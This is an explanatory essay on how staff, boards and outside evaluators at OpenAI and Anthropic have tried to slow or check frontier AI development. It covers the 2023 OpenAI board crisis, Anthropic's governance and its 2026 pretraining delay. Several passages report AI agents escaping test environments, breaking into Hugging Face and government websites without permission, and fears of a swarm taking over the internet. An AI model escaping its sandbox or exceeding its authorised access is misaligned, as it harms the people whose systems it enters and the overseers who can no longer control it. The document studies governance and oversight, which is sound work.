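Events may have done more than staff to renew the White House's interest in AI testing. Trump asked for the safety pact after alarming reports about AI systems. Similarly, the sheep deaths at Dugway and the Vietnam protests helped put chemical and biological weapons on Nixon's agenda. When events prompt action, officials who already know how to test a model are still useful if they remain in government.

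### Protecting dissent in a state-run AI project

Two former officials who told reporters about CAISI's new relationship with the White House stayed anonymous to protect current staff from repercussions. Such fears would matter more if the government built the most powerful AI itself. Hastings-Woodhouse considers a US government project to develop artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at every cognitive task) and proposes ways for its staff to object.

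Several agencies, including the State Department, already have dissent channels. Some only ensure that leaders hear an objection, without requiring them to act on it. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the AI project to have a process that must resolve the disagreement, modelled on the one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. There, an employee who thinks a reactor is unsafe can submit a case to a three-person panel, ideally of technical experts from outside the employee's chain of command, and can appeal the decision. In the AI project, a surrogate could argue the case so that the panel never learns who raised it.

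Technical staff could also stop a training run immediately if they suspected extreme danger. They might have to justify the halt within an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, up to the project's board. Toyota uses a similar system in its factories, where any line worker can pull a cord to stop production. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that a saboteur could abuse this power. It would be safer to let staff request a pause and require another team to review the request quickly, but this might be too slow in an emergency.

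Such a process would have suited Richard Shay, the only reviewer who rejected the Navy's fix for the Polaris missile, because he could demonstrate the problem. It would have been less useful to the scientists who opposed the hydrogen bomb, because they thought the country should not build it even if it worked. A panel of engineers can more easily judge whether a test was adequate than whether the project should exist. Secrecy would also make it harder to raise concerns, because staff on a classified AI project could go to prison for telling a journalist the kind of thing Peurifoy told Senator Glenn.

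The law offers uncertain protection to people who raise concerns. The US Office of Special Counsel calls it "untested" whether whistleblower statutes cover the use of dissent channels. Contractors, who would probably do much of the work, are protected when they report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. An engineer who thinks a model has a 5% chance of escaping control next year might struggle to prove that the danger meets this standard. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that Congress protect anyone who reasonably believes a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely.

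## OpenAI's board and safety staff

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Four days later it agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board. Unlike the scientists, planners and fellows in the earlier cases, who mostly had to persuade someone else to act, the directors had the legal power to act themselves, but they could not make the dismissal last. The company's safety staff had far less power, and many of them resigned over the following year.

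### A charity in charge of a company

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. Training large AI models soon cost more than donors would give, so in 2019 OpenAI created a company, controlled by the nonprofit's board, that could take investors' money.

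The company capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and the nonprofit would get anything above that. Investors had no vote on the board, and the directors owed their duty to the mission even when it conflicted with profit. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who became a director in 2018, later testified that she had believed OpenAI was "structured to resist pressure from investors", according to Piedmont Exedra.

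By 2023 Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, and employees received much of their pay as units that worked like shares. The directors could make decisions that cost Microsoft and the employees a lot of money, but OpenAI could not run for long without their support.

### Why the directors dismissed Altman

The board had six members in November 2023. Three worked at the company: Altman, president Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Sutskever. The others were McCauley, Helen Toner of the Georgetown think tank CSET, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora. Toner and McCauley had ties to effective altruism and are the clearest examples of mission-motivated directors.

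The board said in its statement that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026). Much of the detail came out in spring 2026, when a court in Oakland heard Musk's lawsuit accusing Altman, Brockman and others of betraying the nonprofit's mission. Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying" (Reuters, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026). In an earlier deposition, he said he had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly to Altman. He then wrote the independent directors a 52-page memo and sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak.

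McCauley described lies, resistance to oversight and repeated crises. Robertson and Lopatto (2026) reported from the courtroom that Toner had learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter and was used to the board not knowing much. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the board was an uninformed boss. The directors had formal authority, but Altman controlled most of what they heard.

The accusation most directly related to safety came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. She testified that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. Sutskever's memo contained a similar story, but he had heard it from Murati, so it is not independent evidence. He later admitted he did not know whether the model had gone through the review.

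ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reports that Altman told the jury, "I was not trying to deceive the board," and spoke of misunderstandings. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that the jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026 and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. Those claims were about OpenAI's shift towards profit, so the verdict does not settle whether Altman misled the board.

### Five days in November

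On Friday 17 November, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner voted to dismiss Altman and told him by video call. Microsoft learned of the dismissal just before the public did. The board made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman. Brockman and three senior researchers resigned that evening.

On Saturday, investors and staff pressed for Altman's return. A senior executive told employees that the board had acted because of a breakdown in communication, not because of wrongdoing or anything related to safety practices. According to Sutskever, the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI. The talks were extremely brief.

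On Sunday, Altman went to OpenAI's office on a guest badge to negotiate. The board instead hired Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, as the company's second interim chief executive. Late that night Microsoft announced it was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new research group. When Meyer (2023) summed up the weekend in *OpenAI implosion provides high drama*, both men appeared to have left for good.

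On Monday, employees published a letter threatening to follow them to Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Microsoft had promised jobs for everyone. By that evening, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed, including Sutskever. He testified that he changed sides because he thought the company would otherwise "be destroyed", CTech reports.

Late on Tuesday, the two sides agreed that Altman would return under a new board. Only one of the directors who had dismissed him, D'Angelo, stayed. California Insider reported that Musk's lawyer pressed Altman at the trial about his conditions for returning, which included removing the old board and vetting the new one with the approval of Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Investors with no formal vote on OpenAI's board therefore gained some say over who sat on it.

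### What the directors could not control

OpenAI's directors could dismiss one employee, but they could not make 700 others stay. A single researcher who threatened to resign would have been easy to replace. The 700 had more leverage because they were nearly the whole staff and Microsoft had offered them jobs.

Many employees also had money at stake. Investors had been preparing to buy employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put that sale in doubt. An employee who expected to sell $2 million of shares had a strong reason to want him back, whether or not he had told the directors the truth. The sale went ahead after he returned.

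Some employees signed for other reasons. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety, told the jury she signed because she feared that OpenAI's staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety.

Her reasoning shows why Microsoft's offer was so powerful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the directors value OpenAI at 10 under a new chief executive and at 6 under Altman. If the staff leave and their work stops, the result is worth 0. With a probability q that they leave, keeping Altman out is worth

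*10 × (1 − q)*

and the directors should take him back if q is above 40%. But if the staff would continue the same work at Microsoft, with no nonprofit board above them, the directors might value that at −5. Keeping Altman out is then worth 10 × (1 − q) − 5q, and they should give in if q is above about 27%. Microsoft's offer also raised q, because leaving had become easy.

Sutskever recalled that when executives warned the board that the company would be destroyed without Altman, Toner answered that its destruction would be consistent with the mission. She may have been right about the directors' duty, which was to humanity rather than to the company. But closing OpenAI would have slowed the development of dangerous AI only if its researchers had stopped developing it elsewhere.

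The directors also failed to explain themselves. Shear said he had checked before taking the job that the directors had not acted over a specific disagreement about safety, but nobody told employees much about the actual reason. Publishing the evidence would have exposed Murati, who had supplied most of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo and was running the company. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to tell them about an "evil coup". Employees who heard only that version had little reason to support the board.

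### Whether the board or the structure failed

The case against the board is strong. Sutskever said the board rushed the process because its directors were inexperienced. He did not think to check Murati's stories with the other people in them, and he had not expected employees to feel strongly about the dismissal either way. The directors also chose an interim chief executive before making sure she would support them.

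The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the events. In March 2024, OpenAI published only a summary of the review. According to the summary, the firm attributed the events to a breakdown in trust and concluded that the old board had been entitled to dismiss Altman, but his conduct had not required it.

Toner and McCauley instead argued, in The Economist in May 2024, that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". On this view, a more skilful board would have faced the same investors, the same share sale and the same offer from Microsoft. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers were paying $1,500 an hour, testified that a nonprofit board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing its mission. OpenAI's own review also accepted that the directors had this right, but having it did little to help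 them.

The explanations are hard to separate because the board made so many mistakes. If it had found a willing successor, spoken to Microsoft in advance and shown employees some of its evidence, it might have kept half the staff, which could have been enough. But the directors would still have been asking hundreds of people to risk a lot of money over a dispute they had not witnessed. OpenAI's structure gave employees no reason to side with the board except their belief in the mission.

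### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023, four months before the crisis, OpenAI had announced a Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised to give the team 20% of the computing power the company had "secured to date" over the next four years.

Those last words limited the promise. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023, the team was due 20. If the company's total then grew to 500, the same 20 units would be only 4% of it. The announcement also left unclear whether the team would get its full share at once or gradually over the four years.

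The team apparently received far less than the 20% of computing power it was promised. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the matter, that its share never came close to that level and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests. Leike wrote when he resigned that month that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His account supports Fortune's, though neither he nor Fortune gave the team's actual share. The promise had no schedule, and nobody outside the company could enforce it. After November 2023, one of the team's two leaders was no longer on the board.

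### The departures of 2024 and the exit agreements

Sutskever and Leike left in the same week of May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team. Sutskever later said he had a new vision better suited to a new company, so his departure is weaker evidence of a dispute over safety than Leike's. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned in April, told Fortune in August that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 remained. He thought people had been giving up individually.

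That is one former employee's count of a loosely defined group. Zico Kolter, who chairs the board's safety committee, testified in 2026 that about 200 people worked on safety at OpenAI (Lopatto and Field, 2026). His figure includes people who build guardrails for current products, which is useful work but not what the Superalignment team was set up to do. Kolter also said other teams had taken over some of the dissolved teams' research.

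In October 2024, OpenAI dissolved its AGI Readiness team, which studied how prepared the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence. OpenAI offered the team's members other jobs, but about half, including Campbell, left.

Until May 2024, when Vox revealed the practice, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it and told them they could lose their vested shares if they refused. The threat to their shares restrained people even after they had left. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he believed it would cost him about 85% of his family's net worth. Rotblat had left Los Alamos under a comparable restriction, but he was threatened with deportation rather than financial loss.

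Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents with his signature that contained it. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and within about a week of Vox's first report it began releasing former employees from their promises. Kokotajlo kept his shares. The agreements still make the departures before May 2024 harder to interpret, because people who had serious objections may have signed a promise not to mention them.

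### Brundage's dispute with the company

Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, left when the company dissolved it. In March 2025 he criticised *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI's account of its approach. In it, OpenAI wrote that it had once expected AGI to arrive in a single leap, and had therefore treated GPT-2, a 2019 language model, more cautiously than its abilities warranted. It now expected AGI to arrive in a series of steps, and thought that releasing each system would teach it how to make the next one safe.

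Brundage accused OpenAI of rewriting history. It had released GPT-2 in stages over nine months and reported what it learned along the way, which he considered the same step-by-step approach it was now presenting as new. He worried more about the burden of proof. If staff need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before a company will delay a release, they will usually fail to get a delay, because the strongest evidence comes from the harm they are trying to prevent.

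OpenAI could answer that GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, but a precaution can be justified even if the harm never occurs. The company could also argue that an AI developer learns things from millions of users that it would miss in a laboratory. That argument works best for mistakes it can correct after release.

### Who can stop a release now

OpenAI restructured in October 2025, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the plan. The company became a public benefit corporation, which has a legal duty to a public purpose as well as to its shareholders, and removed the cap on investors' profits. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26% in the company, and that stake was then worth $130 billion, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

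Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding on safety and security. The nonprofit also kept its board's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a model's release even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds.

| Who | Power over a release | Known use by late 2026 |
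|---|---|---|
| Safety and Security Committee | Can require safeguards or halt the release | Two formal requests for delay |
| Nonprofit board | Appoints the company's directors and can remove them | None publicly known |
| Company management | Decides when a model is ready | Held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 |
| Safety staff | Test the model and raise objections | Raised the concerns that delayed GPT-6.1 Astra |

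The committee's power is narrower than the power the old board used in 2023, but probably easier to use. Postponing a model for a month does not cancel employees' share sale or force them to choose between two leaders. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of critics, Kolter testified that nobody had pushed back when the committee formally requested delays, and that its questions had caused other delays. The coalition points out that the dates and reasons remain secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether a delay prevented anything serious or only moved a launch by a few days.

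A committee also needs people who can find out what the company is doing. Not For Private Gain found no evidence that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and the committee's members work part-time. When the group published its review, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the company's board. One critic told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. Kolter's later testimony about the two delays is some evidence against that claim.

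Delaware gave OpenAI's nonprofit a year to have at least two directors who do not sit on the company's board, according to the Delaware Attorney General's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In September 2026 Paul Christiano, the former head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, joined the nonprofit's board and its safety committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano puts the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level, but he joined because he thinks OpenAI could reduce it significantly.

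### Danger before release

The power to stop a release does not prevent harm that a model does during testing. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 700 AI agents took part. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests three days later.

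The committee's authority covers development as well as release, but it is not publicly known whether anyone told its members about the earlier warnings. At the time, OpenAI was merging safety with research and its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from models, but the company says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

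### The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra

The best-documented case of safety staff changing a release came on 28 September 2026. OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model because its researchers had raised concerns, according to AP's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

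The researchers had unusually favourable conditions. OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that agents had entered government websites without permission. Altman was publicly calling for the industry to slow down, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. The researchers' concerns decided which model OpenAI held back, but its leaders already had several reasons to look careful. In 2023, by contrast, the directors had opposed what nearly everyone else at the company wanted.

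Within about a week of the delay, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had violated clear policies on sensitive information and called it a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It denied firing them over safety concerns or for speaking out. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an outside group investigating the Hugging Face break-in. He said OpenAI told him the problem was how he communicated with METR.

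In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni reply that they followed the rules at the time, and that the company was still writing its policies for the investigation while conducting it. Wang had opened a sensitive email in an executive's account, but she says she did so by accident and reported it within minutes. Nobody outside OpenAI can check most of this, and no public evidence connects the dismissals to the delayed model.

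Whoever is right, researchers still at OpenAI have reason to be more careful about talking to outside investigators. Korbak and his colleagues feared that the company would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, but in November OpenAI announced that METR and three other organisations would place assessors inside the company. OpenAI can remove confidential information from the assessors' reports and ask them to delay publication.

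## Anthropic, a company founded by people worried about AI

People who worry about catastrophe run Anthropic, whereas at OpenAI such people sat on the board or worked in research teams while someone else ran the company. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and still share control of it. The safety staff's aims probably match their leaders' as closely there as at any frontier AI company, so Anthropic is a good test of what motivated people do in top positions. But its leaders also have to keep up with rivals, pay for computing power and, since November 2026, answer to stock market investors.

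### Why the founders left OpenAI

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, started out as a biologist and moved into AI in 2014. He was OpenAI's vice president of research until late 2020, when he left with colleagues including his sister Daniela, now Anthropic's president. ABC News' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) describes founders who left with their own ideas about how to develop AI. Amodei said in a 2024 interview that OpenAI's deal with Microsoft was not the reason he left. He thought it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision when he could pursue his own with people he trusted.

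In Hirschman's terms, the Amodeis chose exit when they left OpenAI, but they then founded a competitor. Their departure led to another company building frontier models, whereas Rotblat's move from Los Alamos to medical physics left the bomb project with one fewer physicist. OpenAI also lost people who might have supported its directors in November 2023.

The founders believed their company could lower the risk from everyone's AI, including their rivals'. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), a careful developer publishes its safety methods, attracts the best recruits by behaving responsibly, and tells the public about the dangers. Other companies then copy it. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" and measures its success by comparison with a world without Anthropic.

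### Who can overrule whom

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, as OpenAI has been since 2025. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This legal form lets its directors put safety ahead of profit, but Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* points out that it does not make them directly accountable to anyone else if they choose profit.

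The founders added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who advised the company as outside lawyers, says the trustees would gain the power to elect a majority of the board over time. The trustees now choose four of the seven directors, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). The founders can choose the other three. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock market listing, describes a single special share that gives the founders 50.1% of the ordinary votes.

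凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese account of TechCrunch's reporting, describes an unusual condition on one of the trust's four seats. If the trust fills this seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, a board committee can refuse to approve the decision and send it to a vote of Anthropic's employees. The trust therefore firmly controls three seats, the founders have three, and the employees could decide the seventh in a serious dispute.

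In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and he considers the trust a body for good corporate governance more than for AI safety. In October 2026 the trustees were a global health expert, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, a national security specialist and a Harvard physicist, and one seat was vacant. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* earlier complained that the company kept the trust's details private and that shareholders could apparently overrule it. The 2026 filing disclosed much more about the arrangement, and outside shareholders now have little say in who is on the board.

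OpenAI's employees overruled their board in 2023 by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees could do something similar by voting. But many of them, unlike the trustees, own shares. If the trust wanted a director who would delay a profitable model, these employees might lose money by agreeing.

### How safe practices might spread

Amodei's most specific evidence for the race to the top comes from hiring. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of one of its responsible practices. He asks candidates who accept to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. Once a few candidates have done this, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

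Hiring pressure could spread a practice between companies for the reason Besley and Ghatak give for motivated staff accepting lower pay. A company without the practice has to offer more money to researchers who care about it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival loses 20 researchers a year because it lacks the practice, and could win each of them back for an extra $1 million. If adopting the practice costs $5 million, the rival saves $15 million by adopting it instead of paying them more. If the practice is a long delay to a new model and costs $500 million, the rival will raise salaries or do without the researchers. Hiring pressure should therefore spread cheap practices much more easily than expensive ones.

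Amodei does not say which practices spread this way or which companies adopted them, and he is describing the success of his own strategy. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism, but in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) he suggests that candidates may name a practice because they want to seem a good fit for Anthropic. That would give the other companies recruiting them a false impression of what researchers want.

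Safety frameworks are better evidence, because anyone can check the dates. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into levels by how dangerous their abilities were and set out the safeguards each level required. In it, Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024. Later that month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish their own frameworks.

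This order is consistent with rivals copying Anthropic, but similar frameworks would probably have appeared without the company, perhaps a year later and with weaker promises. METR, the outside evaluation group, had developed the idea under an earlier name and was promoting it to the whole industry. The British government had also asked the leading companies for their safety policies before its summit in November 2023.

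Companies can also copy each other's lapses. When OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

### What Anthropic gave up and what it took back

Amodei says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue, or a large part of its lead, for the sake of its mission. In an early case, Anthropic trained the first version of Claude, its AI model, in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, hoping not to start a rush of investment. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and became the best-known AI company in the world. Anthropic had lost its chance to be first, and the rush of investment began anyway.

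In February 2026 Anthropic made two decisions in one week that seem to point in opposite directions. In one, it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while less careful ones continued, the world could end up less safe. In place of the promise, it offered regular public reports on the risks of its models. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* includes the change in a timeline of the gap between the company's warnings and its conduct.

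The argument has some force, but it would have been just as good in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. By 2026 it was clear that governments and rivals were not going to make matching promises, and the models had become capable enough that Anthropic might have had to stop. Anthropic withdrew the promise when it had become hard to keep, which is when a promise to pause matters most.

A few days later, the company refused the Defense Department's demand to let the military use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted to keep its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. In response, the department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. By refusing, the company risked a contract worth up to $200 million and its business with other military suppliers. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s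 S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that in October the company still included the Pentagon among the risks it described to investors.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours and said it contained similar limits. If those limits hold, Anthropic's refusal may have helped to set a standard, but otherwise the military has only switched suppliers.

Two decisions are too few to establish a pattern, but these two are consistent. Anthropic accepted a large loss to keep a rule about how customers use its models, and gave up a rule that could have stopped it from competing with other leading AI developers. Its founders' theory depends on the company staying near the front of AI development, so the hardest promises for them to keep are those that threaten that position.

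### The September essay and the evaluators

In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called on companies to improve their models more slowly. In 2023 he had thought a slowdown made little sense, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He gave two reasons for changing his mind: AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer of 2026, and after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, he worried that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

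Amodei proposed that every frontier company admit outside evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments try to coordinate with authoritarian countries. Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators, since it cannot carry out the other proposals alone.

The following month Anthropic began giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The team has six members, and Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). Anthropic can, however, remove confidential information. In November it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could share its main conclusions freely, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration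 at Anthropic in October 2026*.

Anthropic said the details could speed up other AI developers. That may well be true, and METR was free to describe in general terms what was missing, but readers still have to take much of the assessment on trust.

Before METR's staff arrived, Gyges (2026) concluded in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not. METR has few people and works from a research centre that also hosts AI company staff, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants the evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

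The arrangement did produce unwelcome news. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, treats METR's findings as substantial evidence that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, is less than two years away unless someone slows it down. A company interested only in its reputation might not have invited METR.

Other companies have taken up the practice. Those that signed a White House accord pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI announced its own embedded assessors in November. Anthropic did this first, which fits Amodei's theory, but OpenAI also had to explain a break-in and might have invited outsiders even if Anthropic had not.

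### Six weeks for Anthropic, three days for everyone else

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, when it learns from an enormous amount of text. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company would wait longer if necessary (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

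Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to work on safety, as Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic had a three-month lead over its nearest rival, a six-week delay would use up almost half of it.

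The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The estimate comes from the group's computer model of how AI speeds up AI research, which projects how much later a milestone would arrive if companies adopted a particular measure. The group reports the median because the inputs are very uncertain and the projections cover a wide range of dates. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of this delay.

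The estimate is so low because Anthropic delayed one training run and did not stop its research. A much simpler calculation than the AI Futures Project's gives the idea. Suppose the next model would make the company's research 6% faster. Doing without it for 42 days costs

*42 × 0.06 ≈ 2.5 days*

of progress. The rest of the research goes ahead with the existing models, and the January run can use whatever the researchers learned in the meantime.

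The project's estimates for other measures, from Lifland and from Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, put the figure in context:

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait before each new model helps with AI research | AI can do all AI research | About 2 weeks |
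| 14-day wait | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | AI can do all AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 15% cap on the computing power used to make models more capable | Runaway progress driven by AI research | About a year |

Amodei wants the law to require the 60- to 90-day wait. In his September essay, he wrote that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to check whether his proposals would delay those abilities by that much. They found that the proposals would not, because researchers could keep using the previous AI model, which would be only slightly worse.

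Amodei and Lifland are measuring different things. The delay sets Anthropic back roughly six weeks in its race with other companies, and it gives the world 2 to 3 more days to prepare. Both estimates can be right, in which case a company can give up half its lead and add only a few days to the time everyone else has.

The delay may have benefits that a count of days leaves out. If it stops a thief from stealing the weights, or produces a model that is less likely to escape its makers' control, it could be worth far more than three days. Outsiders cannot yet tell whether it will do either. One reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the six weeks refining them anyway. Embedded evaluators are in a good position to check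 this, and can publish the answer if Anthropic lets them.

### Whether a careful leader speeds up the race

Anthropic's reputation for caution helps it attract talented researchers, who then help it build more capable models. Its rivals respond by building more capable models too. On this view, the company's main effect is to speed up the race its founders feared, and its good behaviour makes the problem worse by attracting people who would not have worked for anyone else.

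Amodei accepts part of this. He writes that the race to the top works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic leads its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He thinks this is a bad trade because even the best current practices are woefully inadequate. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gives this view some support. After his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned in protest, Hubinger wrote that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

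Anthropic's business plan is further evidence of acceleration. By Mowshowitz's reading of the stock market filing, the plan centres on using AI to build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Amodei distinguishes this from "full" self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding, and he wants a speed limit to prevent that. But Anthropic is poorly placed to judge when self-improvement has gone too far, because it needs the early stages to survive.

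The best reply is that someone else would lead if Anthropic did not. OpenAI, Google and several Chinese companies were building powerful models in 2026, so this race is much easier to verify than the German bomb programme that Szilard feared. In 2022, Anthropic held Claude back and OpenAI released ChatGPT anyway, which also supports the reply. Anthropic adds that democracies must lead in AI so that authoritarian governments do not set the rules.

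If the other companies are only a few months behind, Anthropic's absence would probably have delayed today's models by months rather than years. But for the reply to work, Anthropic also has to be considerably safer than whoever would have taken its place, and a version of its Mythos model escaped from a controlled test environment in April 2026. Every company in the race can give the same reply, and if they all rely on it, none of them will slow down.

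Another reader of StanislavKrym's post put illustrative numbers on the choice. Suppose there is an 80% chance that things go well if Anthropic develops powerful AI quickly, and a 60% chance if another company does. If Anthropic has a one in three chance of being ahead when it matters most, its presence adds

*1/3 × (80 − 60) ≈ 6.7 percentage points*

to the chance of a good outcome. If Anthropic's extra pressure on everyone else takes away 3 points, the world is better off with the company. If it takes away 10, the world is worse off. The race to the top would add something even when Anthropic is behind, by making the leader safer. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, and people who work at Anthropic have an obvious reason to be optimistic about them.

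Lifland rejects the choice between racing and letting others win. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, longer than the American lead over China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible while it negotiates an international deal. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, but the two agree that companies should go more slowly. A careful leader may be most useful here, because a warning from the head of a successful AI company is harder to dismiss than one from an activist.

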